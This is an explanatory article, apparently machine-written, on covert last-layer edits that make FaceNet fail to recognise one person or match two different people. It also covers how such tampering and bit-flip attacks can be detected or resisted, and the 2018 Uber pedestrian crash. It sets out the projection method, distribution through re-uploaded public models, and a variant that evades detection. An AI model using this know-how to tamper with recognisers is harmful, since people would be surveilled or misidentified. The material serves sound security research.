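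The edit merges two people by removing the direction in which they differ, u_1 − u_2. Ben's average direction is roughly (1, 0, 0) and Cleo's is roughly (0, 1, 0), so merging them replaces the first two numbers of every vector with their mean. Ben's first photograph becomes (0.6, 0.6, 0.1) and Cleo's becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which reduces the angle between them from 78° to about 1°. Anna's photographs still match only one another.

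As a side effect, merging shortens the average vectors of both people by a factor of about √2 but leaves the differences between each person's photographs nearly unchanged, so each cone widens. Two photographs of Ben that were 20° apart could end up about 28° apart, and some pairs would cross the threshold. To compensate, the method stretches all vectors by about √2 along the direction that the merged pair now share.

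The last layer can absorb all of this because it only multiplies and adds. It computes y = W h, where h is the list of numbers from the layer before and W is the table of weights. A projection is also a multiplication by a table, P, so

y′ = P W h,

and the attacker stores the product P W in place of W. The new table has the same size as the old one, and the network needs no extra layer. The trick would fail if a non-linear function followed the last layer, but face recognisers rarely have one there.

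### Ten celebrities and four unlikely pairs

Zehavi and colleagues tested two FaceNet models with the same design, one trained on the VGGFace2 collection of photographs and the other on CASIA-WebFace. They measured accuracy on other people with LFW, a standard set of 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They also used SLLFW, a harder variant in which the different people look alike. For each edit, they computed the direction from 90% of the target's photographs and tested the edit on the rest. Each row of the table averages 100 edits of each kind, with randomly chosen targets.

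| Training and test photographs | Accuracy on others before | Accuracy on others after shattering | Shattered person's pairs rejected | Accuracy on others after merging | Merged people's pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
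| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

The results for LFW and SLLFW differ because the researchers set a different threshold for each collection. Telling lookalikes apart requires a smaller angle, which makes it easier to stop the network from matching photos of the same person and harder to make it match photos of two different people. A strict threshold therefore protects an operator better against impostors than against people who want to avoid being recognised.

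The researchers then chose the ten people with the most photographs, all celebrities, because they expected the network to recognise them best. After it was edited for one of them, the network failed to match two photographs of that celebrity in 97.02% (Logan Lerman) to 98.31% (Margot Robbie) of comparisons. To test merging, they picked four pairs of people who look very different. The edited network matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson in 98.47% of comparisons, and the rates for the other three pairs, which included Rihanna and Jeff Bezos, were almost as high. All four rates were above the average for random pairs, so merging, like the relabelling of CIFAR-10 classes, does not seem to depend on resemblance.

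These rates are high, but they apply to single comparisons. A system that films someone for a minute can compare many frames with a watch list. If each comparison had an independent 2.5% chance of a match, 20 comparisons would produce at least one match about 40% of the time. Frames taken moments apart are far from independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a shattered person could not rely on going unrecognised.

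The edits did little harm to the recognition of other people. According to the abstract, accuracy on them mostly fell by less than 0.05%. In 12 of the 22 published experiments with a single edit, it either fell by less than 0.05 points or rose, and the largest fall in any of the 22 was 0.19 points. On LFW's 6,000 pairs, 0.05 points is three wrong answers. The hen-to-goose attack on ResNet-18 had lowered accuracy by almost ten points.

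Several edits can coexist in one model. The researchers shattered all ten celebrities one after another, applying each edit as if the model had not been edited before. Each celebrity's rate of failed matches was at most 1.01 points lower than after a single edit. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, so wrong answers on the 6,000 pairs rose from about 39 to about 68. Installing all four mergers in one model reduced accuracy to 98.98%.

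### Why there is room for so narrow a loss

As with random weight changes, two unrelated directions in a space of 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√512, or about 0.04. Removing one person's direction therefore reduces the squared length of an unrelated person's vector by only 1/512 on average, compared with a third in the three-dimensional example.

The space also fills up slowly. *ArcFace* (2018), which introduced a widely used way of training face recognisers, gives a formula for the expected angle between nearest neighbours when *n* people are spread evenly over all directions. The angle shrinks in proportion to

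n^(−2/511)

for vectors of 512 numbers. Going from 10,000 people to 100 million reduces it by less than 4%.

A person's direction generally combines many units. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) tested a network's 512 final units on photographs of 3,531 people. Every unit helped tell people apart, and randomly chosen subsets still identified people well. Silencing a few units is therefore unlikely to stop the network recognising one person without affecting the others. The projection, which adjusts the outputs of all 512 units together, can do this.

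Real faces, however, are not spread evenly. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, found that features such as hair colour also organise the space, so some people's directions are closer together than they would be by chance. The cones are also wide. *On the Capacity of Face Representation* (2017) estimated that FaceNet and a similar network could tell apart about 100,000 people if the operator accepts false matches in 1% of comparisons, but only 70 if the limit is 0.001%. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions and old networks, but it accounts for how much one person's photographs vary, which the formula for perfectly spread points ignores.

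The effect of many edits also suggests that people's directions overlap more than the simple picture implies. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on detecting such edits, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) edited FaceNet to remove increasing numbers of people. Shattering 40 people lowered accuracy on the others by about 3%, and merging 40 pairs lowered it from 99.8% to 89.8%. If everyone's direction were random, removing 40 of 512 dimensions would reduce the squared length of a stranger's vector by about 8% and hardly change any angles. The harm was larger than that, probably because the edits removed some directions that other people share. Merging may do more harm than shattering because the stretching that accompanies each merger, if Khan and colleagues used it, distorts the space further.

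Shattering also became less effective with many targets. In a model with 57 shattered people, the angles between photographs of the same target had moved back towards those of an ordinary match, and the network recognised some of them again. Mergers kept working, but they made the network worse at recognising everyone else.

### One face or all faces

Prosopagnosia affects familiar faces in general, whereas the edited FaceNet fails to recognise one person but still recognises others. A few photographs of any well-known people would reveal a severe case of prosopagnosia, but they would reveal the edit only if they included at least two of that person.

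A broader version of the same operation produces something closer to human face blindness. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes a way to stop general image encoders from revealing who is in a picture. The method averages the feature vectors of each person in a labelled collection, finds the directions in which these averages differ most, and removes them all. Simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the remaining numbers then identify people at close to chance, even people who were not in the collection, while most of the other information in the vectors survives. A projection can therefore remove one face or nearly all faces, depending on which directions it removes and how many.

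The comparison with patients is also loose because the second Danish group had trouble remembering faces, but not comparing two faces in view. The edited recogniser's only task is to compare faces, and it fails at this for one person.

The edit also leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Khan and colleagues found that in the last non-linear layer of edited models, the representations of a shattered person's photographs were still similar to each other, and those of merged people were still different. Putting the original last layer back would therefore restore recognition at once, but no comparable repair is possible for a patient whose brain tissue has died.

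### How far the result extends

The attacker needs to know the network's design and weights and must be able to replace its last layer, either through access to the model file or through a supplier of it. They do not need the threshold or the photographs that the operator will store. Zehavi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could download a public model, edit it and upload it again as an improved version, since developers often retrain only the last layer for a new task.

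The original evidence comes from one network design. The first version of the study appeared in January 2023, and the figures above come from the June 2024 revision. Khan and colleagues edited 2,000 more copies of the network, merging one pair of people in each of half the copies and shattering four people in each of the rest. They also found the edits highly effective when there were few targets. This independent replication also used FaceNet, so it adds little evidence about other systems. Khan and colleagues caution that the edit may not work on networks without a final linear layer of this kind. The celebrities may also have been favourable cases, because their photographs are common in training collections and may form unusually tight cones.

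Zehavi and colleagues' claim that their method works on "any facial recognition model" of the Siamese type is too strong for the method as published. The main evidence against it comes from Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), who found in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* that the edits worked less well on several leading recognisers. The feature vectors of these recognisers lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. This probably weakens the edits because unrelated directions are less reliably perpendicular in fewer dimensions, so more of a shattered person's photographs still match by chance. But Bowditch and colleagues call this obstacle a weak defence and propose a way for an attacker to overcome it.

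## Testing whether a capable system's perception can be trusted

After an edit that stops it from recognizing one person, FaceNet still scores about 99.3% on a standard test. The score is correct, but the test contains no photographs of that person, so it can't detect the loss. Other checks on a system's perception also miss some faults, so a tester has to choose checks according to what could have gone wrong.

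### How many images each category needs

The most direct way to find selective recognition loss is to test every category separately. Suppose a system's true error rate for one category is *p*, and a tester shows it *n* independent images from that category. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

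The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Images without a single error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% (3/n is too rough here) |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot could therefore recognise the people in all 50 test photographs and still fail to recognise one person in 17. Testing a 1,000-class classifier with 50 images per class takes 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set. Lowering the bound to 0.1% for every class would take three million images, more than twice the size of ImageNet's training set.

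With so many classes, some will also pass by luck. If each of the 1,000 had a true error rate of 6%, about 45 would still get through 50 images without an error. A tester who wants 95% confidence in all 1,000 bounds at once has to replace the 3 in the formula with about 10. The upper bound on the error rate for a class with no errors in 50 images is then 18%.

A complete loss takes far fewer images to find. A tester can detect a general collapse with ten images, and the loss of a single class with ten images per class (10,000 for 1,000 classes) if the network normally gets 80% of that class right. Even an intact network does much worse on some classes. If its normal accuracy on a class is 30%, it will get all ten images wrong by chance about 3% of the time, so the tester should compare each class's score with its own earlier score.

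These figures hold only if the images are independent and resemble what the system will see in use. Ten frames from one video provide little more evidence than one photograph. A test on clean photographs would also miss much of a heavily pruned network's extra sensitivity to noise.

### Losses confined to a few people

A category test averages over the members of the category. If 1% of the people in a test set use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all of them can still find 99% of people. The tester can discover the failure only by thinking of wheelchair users beforehand and scoring them separately.

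The problem is worse with a face recogniser that someone has edited to fail on one person. Suppose it correctly matches two photographs of each of 3,000 randomly chosen people. By the same formula, it could still fail on 0.1% of the population, or 1,000 people in a city of a million. Because the edit affects only one person, testing more randomly chosen people will almost certainly not reveal it.

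Testing is easier for an operator with a fixed list of users. An office with 500 employees can test each of them, and one or two comparisons per employee would probably be enough, since the edited FaceNet rejected about 97% of the hidden person's matching pairs. The office can also compare all 124,750 pairs of employees to find any that the recogniser confuses. It would still miss an edit that makes the recogniser match an employee with an outsider, because it has no photographs of the outsider.

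### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

A test can't detect damage that occurs after it, such as a bit that flips an hour later. An integrity check can detect later changes by examining the weights directly. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Before deployment, the defender computes a signature, a short string of digits that depends on the stored weights. While the network is running, a monitor recomputes the signature and compares it with the original. A good signature changes after almost any alteration to the weights, so the monitor can detect a flip that affects only the recognition of hens without testing the network on photographs of hens.

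The check can take little memory and computation. Velčický and colleagues compare the published figures of two such systems for ResNet-18. RADAR stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. It detects 96.1% of attacks, needs 5.6 kilobytes and adds less than 1% to the computation. HASHTAG detects all of them, needs 1.8 kilobytes and adds 0.01% to the computation. An attacker who can also reach the checksum can defeat RADAR with one additional bit flip.

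Wang and colleagues point out further limits. The monitor must run continuously and be safe from tampering. Some integrity checks work only on particular hardware, and some small computers for robots and other devices lack error-correcting memory. A signature can reveal that the weights have changed but cannot repair them, although an operator who has kept a clean copy can reload it.

The most serious limit of a signature is that it cannot reveal damage that was already there when the defender computed it. If someone edits a face recogniser before a customer downloads it and computes the signature, the customer's later checks will pass as long as the edited weights stay the same. Compression is a separate problem because it changes the weights on purpose. The compressed model's signature therefore cannot match the original's, and the mismatch gives no information about which classes lost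 accuracy.

Comparing the edited recogniser with the original public model would reveal a changed last layer, but honest developers often retrain that layer too. Defences that search for triggers do not help either, because the edit needs none. The edit does leave a mathematical trace. If *u* is the direction it removed, then every feature vector y′ of the edited network satisfies

u · y′ = 0,

whereas an ordinary recogniser's vectors vary at least a little in every direction. A tester could look for a direction without variation. An attacker could respond by shrinking that component almost to zero instead of removing it. Zehavi and colleagues present both a method for detecting their edit and a variant that evades detection.

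### Making stored weights harder to change

Other defences try to make an attack require more bit flips, or to limit the harm from each flip.

| Defence | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Aegis*: classifiers at several depths, chosen at random | Up to 2 points of accuracy; a model of 58.3 MB grows to 65.6 MB, and one of 1.9 MB to 6.1 MB | With at most 50 flips, attacks on single photographs succeed 0.3% to 20% of the time, compared with 52% to 100% without it |
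| *DeepNcode*: longer codes for each weight | 50% to 125% more memory; about 37% more time if the computer decodes the weights for every image | On average 6.6 to 12.4 times as many flips for the same attack |
| Protecting selected sign bits | Extra storage for the protected bits | Guarding 1% of ResNet-50's weights cuts the average loss of accuracy from 94% to 1.3% |

*Aegis* adds small classifiers to the inner layers of a network, so that an image can get its label before it reaches the last layer. For each image, the program randomly picks three to five of these classifiers and uses the label from the first one whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If none does, it uses the label from the deepest one it picked. An attacker who has altered only the last layer will therefore fail to change the labels of most images. Wang and colleagues also trained the added classifiers on the outputs of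 deliberately damaged networks, and left the original weights unchanged. Because many images get their labels early, the protected networks took 46% to 59% of the original time on two small computers.

*Aegis* gives weaker protection against an attacker who knows about it and targets all the exits. Across eight combinations of network and image collection, such attacks on single photographs succeeded between 10% and 61% of the time. The researchers tested attacks on single photographs and attacks that plant backdoors, but not attacks that make one class look like another. The stealthy class attacks on CIFAR-10 changed only the last layer, so *Aegis* would probably obstruct them too. Because *Aegis* chooses exits at random, a partly successful attack may affect the same photograph on one run but not the next, which makes testing harder.

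Their comparison with older defences included one against general damage that restricts weights to −1 and +1, so that no flip can create an enormous value. In networks protected this way, the single-photograph attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in all eight settings, including four in which it had succeeded only 52% to 81% of the time without the defence. A network that resists collapse may therefore be easier to damage selectively.

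*DeepNcode* stores each weight as a longer string of bits and treats only some of the possible strings as valid. In ordinary 4-bit storage, changing −3 to 5 takes one flip. In the shortest *DeepNcode* version it takes seven, because Velčický and colleagues assigned the strings that differ most to the pairs of values that attackers swap most often. Any two valid strings differ in at least three places, so one or two flips within a weight produce an invalid string, which the decoder can detect. The method leaves accuracy unchanged and requires no retraining. It raised the average number of flips needed for the stealthy class attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20 from 16 to 196.

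The researchers calculated these numbers from attacks on unprotected networks, without running new attacks on the protected ones. They counted the flips that the same weight changes would need in the new code. An attacker who plans around the code could choose changes that need fewer flips, so the guaranteed minimum is three flips per altered weight, well short of twelve. The method also depends on nobody tampering with the decoding program.

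Galil and colleagues report that their sign attack can get around *DeepNcode*. The attacker looks for the nearest valid string that decodes to a number of the opposite sign. Each sign change then requires several bit flips, but two sign changes can ruin a large classifier, so two dozen flips or fewer may still be enough.

They propose protecting only the sign bits they rank as most dangerous, either by storing extra copies and taking a majority vote or by using error-correcting codes. For 1% of ResNet-50's weights, two extra copies of each sign bit would take only about 60 kilobytes. They tested the idea on a different attack, which searches for up to ten flips that lower overall accuracy. Protecting just 250 of ResNet-50's weights reduced the average accuracy loss from 94% to 39%. They write that protecting 1% of the weights nullified the attack on every model, but in their own figures MobileNet-V2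 still lost 44%.

This defence works better against general collapse than against selective loss. The ranking favours large weights in early layers, which all classes depend on, whereas an attack on one class may change only the last layer. To protect the recognition of people, a developer would need a separate ranking based on the weights that matter for that class.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

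A system that became unsure whenever it was wrong could warn its users. Classifiers usually express confidence as a probability, computed from the class scores z_1, z_2 and so on:

probability of class *i* = exp(z_i) / (the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes).

The toy network's confidence after damage depends on where the damage is. The table follows its answers for the picture of a person.

| State of the toy network | Scores for person, coat stand, cup | Label | Confidence |
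|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8, 4, 0 | Person | 98.2% |
| One weight in the "person" row has changed sign | −4, 4, 0 | Coat stand | 98.2% |
| The face feature is silent | 2, 4, 0 | Coat stand | 86.7% |

A rule that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human would catch the error caused by the silenced feature but miss the one caused by the changed weight, because the damaged network is exactly as confident in the wrong label as the intact one was in the right label. A deliberate attack is likely to resemble the changed weight. *T-BFA* searches for bit flips that raise the probability of the wrong label, and therefore the network's confidence in it.

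Experiments on damaged models give mixed evidence about whether failures can be detected early. *BEFORE THE FLIP* describes compression narrowing the gap between "yes" and "no" before any answer changes. When this happens, falling confidence is an early warning. But in the five-unit lesion by Lu and colleagues, monitoring only perplexity would have given no warning until the model's language collapsed.

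Another option is to ask a model whether it can still recognise faces. The studies that damaged Topo-Omni, LLaVA and Gemma measured what the models could still do, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether a model would report the fault, but there is reason to doubt that it would. The layers after Topo-Omni's suppressed face units had no second view of the picture to check their input against. Gemma's wrong answer about the barking hummingbird was fluent, so nothing in its style showed that it was wrong. People with brain damage may misjudge their deficit even though they can remember how well they used to see, and a model with fixed weights has no record of its earlier performance unless someone supplies one.

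External records are more promising. If a household robot usually applies the label "person" fifty times a day and then stops using it, a count of labels will reveal the change even if the robot was confident in every answer. Limits on the size of activations would catch an exponent flip that produces a number around 10^37. But the label count would be of little use for rare categories, and the limits would miss the changed weight in the toy network, whose numbers all stay within their normal range.

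### Clinical tests on undamaged models

A model can lack basic visual abilities without any damage. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests containing 1,586 images. Twenty-nine tests came from batteries that clinicians and researchers use with patients, and 22 came from experimental psychology. The researchers compared the models with healthy adults, using published scores or new data from 60 volunteers. Most of the images could not have been in the models' training data, because the researchers had scanned them from printed or restricted material or generated them for the study.

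The clinical criterion for a deficit, a score more than two standard deviations below the human average, could be applied to 50 tests. GPT-4o and Claude had deficits on 18 of these tests and Gemini on 16. All three named ordinary pictures of objects at least as well as people. They did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles, and at recognising overlapping shapes. They could name separate letters at a human level, but their accuracy fell considerably when the same letters overlapped.

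These results are good evidence against inferring that a model can compare two lines because it can name difficult pictures, though a doctor may reasonably infer this about a person. They also matter for testing after damage, because a model that does worse than humans may have done so from the start. Its scores should therefore be compared with its own scores from before the damage.

The exact profile is less certain. Most tests of high-level vision asked the model to name something, while most of the others asked it to match or compare images, so the models' difficulty may lie partly in the type of task. Tangtartharakul and Storrs also mention work on open models which found that the vision encoder contained the necessary information but the language part could not use it well. One of the batteries has only five trials per test, so even a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of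 45%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The instructions required a definite answer even when the model was unsure, as clinicians sometimes require of patients, so the scores don't show whether the models had any sign that they were guessing. The face test kept the faces in view, so it might miss a face-memory problem like the one in the second Danish group. A model could also pass every test and still be unable to recognise an alligator, because the batteries sort tests mainly by visual process.

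### Second models and other sensors

Engineers often add a second system in case the first one fails. Suppose two detectors miss a pedestrian with probabilities p_1 and p_2, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. They both miss the same pedestrian with probability

p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1 (1 − p_1) p_2 (1 − p_2)).

If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about once in 200 cases, so adding the second detector only halves the number of misses.

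How much a second model helps depends on the source of the damage. Two copies of a network in separate memories will usually disagree after a random fault, because the same bit is unlikely to flip in both. Velčický and colleagues note that duplication fails against an attacker who can place the same fault in both copies. It also fails if both copies come from the same previously edited file.

Two separately trained networks are a better safeguard against tampering, since the flips that work on one may not work on the other. But the results of Hooker and colleagues imply that heavy pruning tends to harm the same classes in separately trained networks. A second network pruned in the same way could therefore miss the same category as the first, and their outputs would still agree.

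Models from different companies can also have similar weaknesses. In the clinical tests, every pair of models had scores that correlated above 0.79. This correlation is across tests, so it cannot be used as ρ, which describes failures on the same image. But it suggests that if one model is poor at judging overlapping shapes, another of the same generation probably is too.

A different kind of sensor avoids some of these problems. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it can detect a person whom a damaged camera network has labelled a coat stand. Much of this advantage disappears if one program merges the lidar and camera data and all later decisions depend on the label it assigns.

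### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved a design of this kind. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck a woman crossing a dry, lit road. The system failed because of the way its developers had built it, not because it was damaged or because anyone had tampered with its weights.

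The woman, Elaine Herzberg, was 49 and was walking her bicycle outside a crosswalk. According to KPBS (2019), the car combined radar, lidar and a camera to detect objects and work out where they were heading. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) quotes investigators as saying that the system "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path".

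The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the system changed its classification of her several times. Smart Cities Dive lists "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other" among the labels, but "pedestrian" contradicts the investigators' statement. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the system also reset its tracking with each change, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

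To predict an object's path, a system needs its speed and direction, which it can estimate from a series of positions. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second covers almost three metres in two seconds, nearly the width of a traffic lane. If the system discards the earlier positions whenever the label changes, it restarts with a single position, which isn't enough to distinguish walking from standing still. The sensors may have measured every position correctly, but the later stages no longer use the earlier measurements.

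At 1.5 seconds before the impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The system treated her as a stationary obstacle and planned to steer around her. Moments later it classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, which made that plan useless. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at 40 miles per hour, a speed at which it would cover about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 21 metres in 1.2 seconds.

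The changing label was one of several causes. The developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually. The human operator was also looking away from the road. Uber later told the investigators that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

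A rule to brake for any object in or near the lane, whatever its label, would have depended less on the classification, as would a tracker that keeps an object's past positions when its label changes. The danger would be different for the household robot, because its label for people is wrong but stable. It would keep a complete record of a person's movements, but might still plan its route as if the person were a coat stand and would not move.
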